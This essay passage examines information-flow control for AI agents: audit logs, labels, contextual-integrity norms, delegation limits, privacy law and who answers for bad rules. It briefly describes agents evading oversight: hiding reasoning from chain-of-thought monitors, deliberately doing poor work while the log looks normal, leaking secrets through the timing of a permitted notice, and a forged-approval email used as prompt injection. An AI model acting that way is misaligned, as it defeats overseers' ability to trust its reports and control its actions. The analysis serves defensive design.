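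Investigators often examine the reasoning a model writes before acting. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable basis for oversight. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives some reasons to expect this to continue. Better base models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write.

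Flow records become more useful when a model's written reasoning becomes unreliable, because they don't depend on the model's account of itself. Investigators can use them to establish which secrets an agent had read and which of its messages the rules allowed. But the records can't replace reliable reasoning, because they contain no evidence of what the model was trying to do. For example, if an agent deliberately does poor work while respecting every label, its log will look normal.

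A record also doesn't show whether the rule was sensible. In Alex's inbox, the policy engine blocks a note thanking Priya for her figures. A reviewer could reconstruct that decision perfectly and still conclude that a thank-you note shouldn't need approval. A clear record of a bad decision still helps whoever has to fix the rule.

### Exceptions that leave no entry

APPA comes closest to logging every exception, but Kravchenko and colleagues describe its guarantee as authorised and audited release, which is weaker than noninterference. They advise companies to audit the rulings and warn that badly configured tools or authorities "can create false assurance".

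An empty log could give that false assurance. If someone mislabels a payroll ledger as public, an agent can send it out without a ruling on an exception, so the log records none. A month without exceptions may mean that agents behaved well, or that the labels were too permissive to flag violations.

Other systems build exceptions into the tracking itself. FIDES doesn't protect secrets that an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions, and it lets a policy accept short answers such as yes or no. Garby and colleagues accept that each relaxation is defensible, but they object that on any given run, a reviewer can't tell an intended release from a real leak that looks the same. For instance, if an agent posts a prewritten notice only when sales have risen, the post can reveal that sales rose, but the record shows only a public notice going to the public.

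Better records could partly answer this objection. FIDES stores an answer's type in its label, so an operator could log each short answer that a policy allowed and add up how many bits those answers could carry. An operator could also list every public message sent after the agent had read a secret. That list would include the suspicious notice along with many harmless messages, and someone would have to sort them.

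Searching an LLMbda program for the word `endorse` works well if a company checks the program once and uses it for years. But Randori writes a new program for each task and chooses its own endorsements, so a company would have to review every program. The reviewer would see where the agent made an exception, but the exception would still be based on the model's guess about what the user wanted.

### What happens when people read the logs

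Nobody appears to have published a study in which people used flow-control records to explain an agent's decisions, or one that compared their accuracy with that of people using classifier scores. The claim that flow control makes safety decisions more transparent therefore rests mostly on how the systems work.

The nearest evidence comes from GitHub's own logs. GitHub's *[integrity] DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) from 19 March counts 1,543 items that the gateway removed in a week, across 52 workflow runs. Of these, 95% were removed on a single day, which the report attributes to a burst of new activity on issues rather than a change in the system. The 1 April report of the same title counts 439 removals in 13 runs.

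All 439 removals had the same recorded reason, "integrity", so that field didn't help distinguish them. The other fields showed that one tool, which lists issues, accounted for 78% of the removals, and that two workflows that sort incoming issues accounted for 315 of them. The filter may have been protecting these agents from strangers' text as intended, or someone may have set the minimum too high for agents whose job is to read what strangers write. A maintainer would have to open some of the removed issues to find out.

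*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a study of authorisation rules for agents, includes a different kind of audit. Anthropic's Claude models helped to label the test scenarios, and a person outside the research team then reviewed 40 of the labels and agreed with all of them. These covered 24 cases where the models had disagreed about a harmful action and 16 where they had agreed. Even if those 16 were a random sample, the error rate among all the agreed cases could be as high as 17%, with 95% confidence. The reviewer was also checking labels for an experiment rather than explaining why a working system had blocked something.

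### Transparent to whom?

An agent's user needs a short explanation at the moment of decision, such as Microsoft's list of the people who would gain access to a message. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists transparency among its five principles for agents and describes a mode in which Claude shows the user its whole plan before starting. A plan lists the steps to expect but not the confidential data each step will carry, so labels could add that information. Anthropic also acknowledges that users may find it harder to follow work divided among several sub-agents.

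Filtering can make an agent less transparent to its user. GitHub's gateway removes untrusted items without telling the agent. An agent asked for a summary of new bug reports may therefore say there are none when strangers have filed ten. The workflow's run summary includes a count of removed items, but someone who reads only the agent's answer won't see it.

The operator can learn from patterns across many runs. GitHub Next recommends starting with a strict minimum, reviewing what the gateway removes, and relaxing the minimum if the workflow needs more. An operator who sees the same harmless call blocked every day can also correct the label or the policy.

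An auditor needs evidence the operator can't alter and a record of the chain of people and programs behind each action. Labels record where data came from, but not who delegated the work. Nian and colleagues describe a case where one agent passes a task to a second agent, which uses an outside company's add-on to fetch sensitive data. If the log shows only the second agent's call, the auditor can't tell who started the task or how the add-on became involved.

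Giving an auditor the full log can leak private information. A log that quotes an agent's sources should carry the join of their labels. If the log for Alex's inbox quotes both Priya's and Marco's emails, only Alex may read it, which excludes the company's auditor. The company could record only labels and document numbers, or formally grant the auditor access. Leaving out the text reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because even the fact that an agent opened a file about a merger may be secret. GitHub's filtering log also contains the usernames of people whose comments the gateway removed, most of whom have probably done nothing wrong. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how a log may be designed, and Wang and colleagues list auditing that respects privacy as an open problem in the field.

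Explanations given to outsiders need even more care. In one of Kravchenko and colleagues' test tasks, an agent answers a customer's support request while filing an internal report on that customer's suspicious transactions. The rules forbid telling the customer about the investigation. If the agent told the customer that it couldn't send part of its reply because the text drew on a suspicious-activity report, it would reveal the investigation.

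The public can inspect very little of how these safety decisions are made. The code that labels GitHub data is open, so anyone can see how it treats a search across public and private repositories, but companies usually keep their policies and logs private. Anthropic notes that developers test their agents' resistance to prompt injection with their own methods and that nobody independently verifies the results.

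Publishing flow rules would be less risky than publishing a classifier, because an attacker can't get past a label by rewording a text. But attackers could use a published list of trusted accounts to choose whose password to steal, so a company could publish the rules and keep that list private.

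## Can organisations and regulators govern agents through flow rules?

Publishing a flow rule lets outsiders check what an agent may send and to whom, but it doesn't show whether the rule is good. In Alex's inbox, the policy engine kept the sales figures from Marco because the company had not yet authorised him to see them. Someone at the company made that decision, and an organisation that governs its agents through flow rules has to make many like it. A regulator has to judge whether the organisation made them properly.

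### What makes a flow proper

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the most influential answer, a theory called contextual integrity. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that privacy doesn't depend on keeping information secret. It depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting it belongs to, such as medicine, school or friendship. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, gives the example of a mortgage applicant who signs a waiver so that a bank can obtain a credit report. A norm for this flow has five parts:

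- **Sender:** the credit bureau.
- **Recipient:** the bank.
- **Subject:** the applicant, whom the information is about.
- **Type of information:** the fields of a credit report.
- **Condition of transmission:** the applicant has signed a waiver.

Changing any one part can make the flow improper. Sending the same report to the applicant's landlord would break the norm, even though the information is no more sensitive. Nissenbaum therefore expects a scheme to fail if it only classifies information as sensitive or not sensitive. The subject's consent is only one possible condition, and others include "in confidence", "as required by law" and "sold".

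Nissenbaum thinks people who know a field, such as doctors or teachers, are better placed than privacy specialists to work out its norms. But explicit norms cover only a fraction of everyday flows, and new technology creates flows that nobody had considered. For these, Nissenbaum proposes comparing the new flow with the old one by asking in turn how it affects the interests of the people involved, whether it is fair and respects values such as civil liberties, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. For example, if lax access to medical records makes patients avoid diagnosis, it harms other people's health as well as the patients' privacy.

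A policy engine can't make this comparison. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) objects that attempts to apply contextual integrity to language models tend to encode fixed norms, taken from legal codes, surveys or the researchers' own judgement. A company can reply that it needs a fixed rule to run a system today, but it then also needs someone with the authority to change the rule when the norm changes.

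### A patient's record becomes a policy

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to prepare insurance claims. The clinic's norm is that a treating doctor may send a patient's bill to the patient's insurer if the patient has signed an authorisation that is still valid. Therapy notes must stay with the doctor and the patient. The clinic could translate the norm like this:

| Part of the norm | In the clinic | In the flow-control system |
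|---|---|---|
| Sender | Treating doctor | The agent acts for a doctor whom the clinic has assigned to this patient |
| Recipient | The patient's insurer | The insurer is in the bill's reader set |
| Subject | The patient | A patient number stored with the label |
| Type of information | Bill or therapy notes | A different reader set for each type |
| Condition | Valid authorisation | The policy engine checks a consent register before sending |

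The bill's readers are {doctor, patient, insurer}, and the notes' readers are {doctor, patient}. If R is the set of recipients and S the set of permitted readers, the agent may send a claim when

R ⊆ S, and the register contains a valid authorisation for this patient and this insurer

An agent that reads only the bill can send the claim. If it reads the notes first, the claim's readers become

{doctor, patient, insurer} ∩ {doctor, patient} = {doctor, patient}

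and the policy engine blocks it. The agent could still send the bill by passing it along as a hidden variable, as in FIDES.

In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for retrieving clinical documents. Each document's label lists the roles that may receive it, such as doctor or billing specialist, and a separate record lists which patients each person works with. For most documents, a requester must have both a permitted role and an assignment to the patient. The system refuses a doctor who asks while acting as an administrator, because the doctor role counts only in the medical setting.

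Laws can have the same structure. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, describe the first complete translation of two US privacy laws into logic, covering financial records and the privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They built on earlier work by Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, which expressed norms of transmission in a logical framework. They divide a law's clauses into positive norms, which permit a disclosure, and negative norms, which add a requirement. If P₁ to Pₘ are the positive norms that apply and N₁ to Nₖ the negative ones, a disclosure complies when

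(P₁ or … or Pₘ) and N₁ and … and Nₖ

Under HIPAA, a disclosure needs only one clause that permits it, but it must meet every requirement that applies. For example, one clause permits disclosures for treatment, while another requires the patient's authorisation before most disclosures of psychotherapy notes.

### What the labels leave out

The consent check in the clinic's policy is separate from the lattice. The ordering of labels doesn't account for time, so the reader set {doctor, patient, insurer} stays the same after the authorisation expires. The policy engine can check the register each time the agent tries to send something, but withdrawing consent can't recall a claim the insurer has already received. Zhou and Zhang add that a request may be in progress when the permission ends. If the sender has had no confirmation, cancelling the permission can stop a second attempt but can't establish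 whether the first one arrived.

Some flow rules include conditions that can only be met later. Under HIPAA, a hospital may list a comatose patient in its directory without first offering a chance to object, but it must offer that chance once it becomes practicable. When the hospital adds the patient's name, no system can check whether it will meet this obligation.

Purpose is even harder to check. A label can list permitted purposes as easily as permitted readers, and joining two labels can keep only the purposes they share. But someone has to state the purpose of each call, and the label can't show whether the statement is true. The same record may go to the same doctor for treatment or out of curiosity. Datta and colleagues also cite a clause that lets a hospital report a death to the police if it suspects a crime, so compliance depends on what someone at the hospital believed.

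Necessity depends on what else the agent could have done. In Zhou and Zhang's example of the report, a plan that uses an outside service may need every permission it asks for, yet the agent could have done the work on the company's own machines. Writing A(π) for the permissions that plan π requires and G for those the user has granted, they propose looking for a plan that is good enough and satisfies

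A(π) ⊆ G

and then choosing among such plans partly by how much data each exposes. A label check examines one call at a time, so it can't show that a less intrusive plan was available.

Norms also break a rule of Denning's lattice, that if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may flow from A to C. A hospital may want records to pass from doctors to an anonymising office, and from that office to researchers, but never from doctors to researchers directly. The hospital has to treat the office's work as a declassification, which the lattice alone doesn't provide.

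Datta and colleagues conclude that controls applied when data is released can't enforce all of such a law, so an organisation must also audit disclosures afterwards. Their algorithm uses the log to mark each condition in the law as true, false or unknown. It checks everything it can and returns the rest, which it checks again as the log grows. Human auditors handle the remaining questions of purpose and belief. A second algorithm learns from past audits how often to inspect each kind of disclosure on a limited budget.

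### Fixed rules outside the model

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that a company should decide once whether an agent may take an action, then enforce that decision across its network, identity, endpoint and data systems. A component called the "reasoning plane" makes the decision by comparing the proposed action with the company's policy, the agent's delegated authority and what has happened in the session. For example, if an agent has read confidential material, the policy may forbid it to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session, much as a context label would.

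Besides allowing or blocking an action, the component can pause it, refer it to a person, change its arguments, defer it until some condition holds, reduce the agent's permissions, or roll back something already done.

Tallam also limits what agents can pass to one another. If a manager delegates to one agent, which delegates to a second, the second agent's authority is

C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃

where each C is the set of unexpired permissions held at one step of the chain. A compromised agent therefore can't gain a permission that the manager never had. The intersection alone doesn't limit the total, however. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises the purchase of one item. If the agent delegates to two others and each may buy one, they can buy two without either exceeding its own limit. The agents need a shared record in which one of them reserves the purchase before making it.

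Tallam's evidence is modest. A working version of the policy core made each decision in a few microseconds and calculated delegated authority correctly in every trial. But Tallam gives only informal arguments for the architecture's main guarantees and has not tested the full system on a benchmark with live agents.

Fixed rules also have to suit tasks that nobody foresaw. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to comment on one issue in a software project. The narrowest safe policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy has to change while untrusted text is already in the agent's context. A company can write broad limits in advance, but something has to derive the narrow policy from each request.

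### A reasoning engine that weighs the context

*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model make more of these judgements. Its framework, Agent Access Control, gives the decision to a reasoning engine separate from the agent's main model. The engine weighs who is asking, their relationship with the agent, the setting, their apparent intent, and legal, ethical and cultural norms. It can shorten, redact or paraphrase an answer instead of refusing the request.

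In one example, a senior manager and a junior analyst each ask for a summary of a confidential quarterly report. The manager receives detailed figures and client information. The analyst receives an overview that leaves out the sensitive figures and client names and replaces a proprietary strategy with a general remark about "exploring new markets".

The analyst gets a useful summary, which a permitted-flow rule on the whole report would have blocked. The engine might also handle a request that no administrator had anticipated. But the analyst can't know in advance what the engine will release, and an administrator can't work it out from a written rule. The remark about new markets may itself be the secret. Like FLOWSEAL's checker, the engine would declassify data each time it released a paraphrase, so the company would have to trust it. People would also have a reason to lie about their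 intent, because the engine considers it.

Li and colleagues hope to avoid some of this by having a neural network interpret the situation and formal logic make the final decision in a repeatable and explainable way. If the network misjudges the setting, though, the logic will consistently apply the wrong rule. Li and colleagues claim that their approach would make safety decisions more transparent, but the paper is a proposal, with no working system or test.

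Thornton and colleagues tested a narrower version of the idea, in which a model writes the rules and ordinary software enforces them. They first wrote labels for 105 synthetic clinical documents themselves and checked 2,520 combinations of document and requester. With these labels, the software made every decision as intended. They then had models write the labels, in seven configurations that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4.

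| Measure | Range across the seven configurations |
|---|---|
| Documents given the right sensitivity level | 78% to 86% |
| Documents given exactly the right list of roles | 23% to 80% |
| Forbidden disclosures that the gate then allowed | 9 to 64 |
| Proper disclosures that the gate then blocked | 26 to 100 |
| Decisions that changed when the model labelled the same documents five times | 13 to 124 |

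One person's labels served as the standard, so some "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. But the differences between runs don't depend on those labels, and they mean a company's policy would partly depend on which run it kept. A majority vote over five runs didn't reliably help, and in one configuration it allowed more forbidden disclosures than any single run.

Newer models than these now exist, but they may not solve the problem. A document's text usually shows that it contains a diagnosis, but not which staff the clinic has decided may see it. A separate test used 214 disclosures from HIPAA court cases, where the rule is public. The most accurate configuration agreed with the court-based answer 87.8% of the time, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

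Thornton and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet tested, having a model describe each document and an accountable person approve the list of recipients. The clinic or company could treat the analyst's summary in the same way, by approving a redaction program for junior staff in advance. The analyst would then get an overview, and the result would stay predictable.

Neither approach can distinguish a true claim from a false one without evidence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, consider an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Suppose the agent sees exactly the same evidence whether the claim is true or an attacker invented it. If it pays with probability p, then

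chance of paying the attacker = p, and chance of refusing the honest traveller = 1 − p

The two error rates always add up to 1, whether a fixed rule or a reasoning engine makes the choice. Lowering both requires more evidence, such as the department's approval records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show how often an agent will face two situations it can't tell apart, but they expect such cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision. For refunds, a rule that requires an entry in the approval system seems better than an engine that judges how convincing the email is.

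### What existing standards and laws require

US and European rules already impose duties that flow control could help an organisation meet, though none of the duties described below requires tracking labels through an AI agent.

| Text | What it requires | How flow control could help |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, control AC-4 | Enforce the organisation's approved policies on information flow within and between systems | A policy engine can enforce them on tool calls |
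| GDPR, Article 5 | Collect personal data for specified purposes and don't use it in ways incompatible with them | Labels can record permitted purposes |
| GDPR, Article 25 | Build data protection into systems through suitable technical and organisational measures | Restrictive default labels can limit who receives data |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | The log can include labels and exceptions |
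| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Give deployers clear information about how a high-risk system works and its limits | The provider can describe the flow rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them | Blocked calls can go to a person |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Flow rules can limit the damage from prompt injection |

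AC-4 comes closest. It is one of the security controls in a catalogue that NIST, the US standards agency, publishes for federal systems and that many private organisations also use. The basic control doesn't specify a mechanism, so a firewall can satisfy it in some systems. An optional enhancement describes comparing security and privacy attributes attached to the data, its source and its destination, which amounts to label checking. The enhancement wasn't written for language models and doesn't specify how labels should pass through one.

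NIST is working on guidance for agents. In January 2026 it published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, and Riggs, Hamin and colleagues have since summarised the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* promotes industry-led standards and open protocols. The project closest to AC-4 is NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which will adapt the catalogue to particular uses of AI. (An executive order in September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) NIST plans separate sets of controls for single agents and groups of agents, but in October 2026 the project's page had only a concept paper and an outline for predictive systems.

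The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, limits purposes more directly than AC-4 does, but it leaves the organisation to specify them. Nissenbaum criticises privacy principles in general for this, because a rule limiting use to a stated purpose protects very little if whoever collects the data may choose any purpose. A company could label every customer record "for improving our services" and enforce the label perfectly. Article 25 may eventually matter more, because what it requires depends on the state of the art and the cost of a measure. If flow control becomes cheap and common, a regulator could find it harder to accept systems without it.

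The four AI Act articles apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring or to assess people's credit. An agent that sorts ordinary email would probably not be covered. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The date for a given agent depends on the type of system and the outcome of that proposal.

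A regulator could use flow rules without prescribing a technology, much as HIPAA regulates disclosures. A hospital must comply with HIPAA whether a clerk or an agent sends the record. A regulator could forbid an agent to send a certain type of data to a certain type of recipient unless a stated condition is met, then ask the company to show how it enforces the rule. This works best when software can check the condition. A rule that depends on purpose or necessity would still need human audits.

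### Who is responsible for a wrong label or rule

Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment in which it runs. It notes that most policy discussion concerns the model, but that a poorly configured guardrail or an overly permissive tool can undermine a well-trained model. The party best placed to prevent a failure therefore varies.

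The tool provider knows what its tool does and where its data comes from. If a search tool labels private text public, as the first version of GitHub's search rule would have done, an ordinary customer is unlikely to notice. The provider also has to announce changes. Zhou and Zhang note that a tool may begin forwarding data to another company without changing its name or arguments, so an old approval would appear to cover a disclosure that nobody considered. They suggest that providers publish an "effect contract" listing the data a tool may read or send, its recipients and anything it may change.

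The agent's developer has to make sure that restrictions reach the tool intact. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, and the policy records this correctly. The system then gives the agent a credential that permits it to send mail. The mail service accepts the credential but has no record of the permitted summary or recipient, so the agent can send anything to anyone even though every component follows its own rules.

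The organisation that deploys the agent decides who may read data, for what purposes, and with what exceptions. If a clinic forgets to record that a patient has withdrawn consent, the tool provider and developer can't correct the mistake. In Thornton and colleagues' design, a named "policy authority" is accountable for these choices, and an administrator can trace a bad decision to one label or rule and fix it.

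Who must pay depends on contracts and local law as well as on the cause. Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data remains responsible for compliance when it hires another company to process the data. A clinic therefore can't meet its duty to patients by citing a vendor's label, though it may have a claim against the vendor. The clinic may also be unable to check the vendor's labels, which is a reason for regulators to place some duties directly on tool providers.

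### Proper flows and unfair decisions

Agents can follow every flow rule and still make wrong decisions. Suppose the clinic's claim reaches the right insurer, with the patient's valid consent and no therapy notes. The insurer's agent could still wrongly reject the claim because it misreads the policy or treats patients from poorer districts as likely fraudsters. Tallam accepts this limit, stating that the architecture governs delegated action and not the model's behaviour.

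Flow rules can help to a limited extent. The insurer can keep a patient's ethnicity out of the agent's context, or treat a rejection as a consequential action that needs a person's approval. But a postcode may reveal much the same information as ethnicity, and a reviewer who approves nearly every request won't catch many bad rejections. Hiding ethnicity can even make discrimination harder to find, because an auditor usually needs to know each patient's ethnicity to compare rejection rates between groups. The insurer would need a separate rule that lets the auditor see ethnicity but not the agent, and someone would still have to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable.
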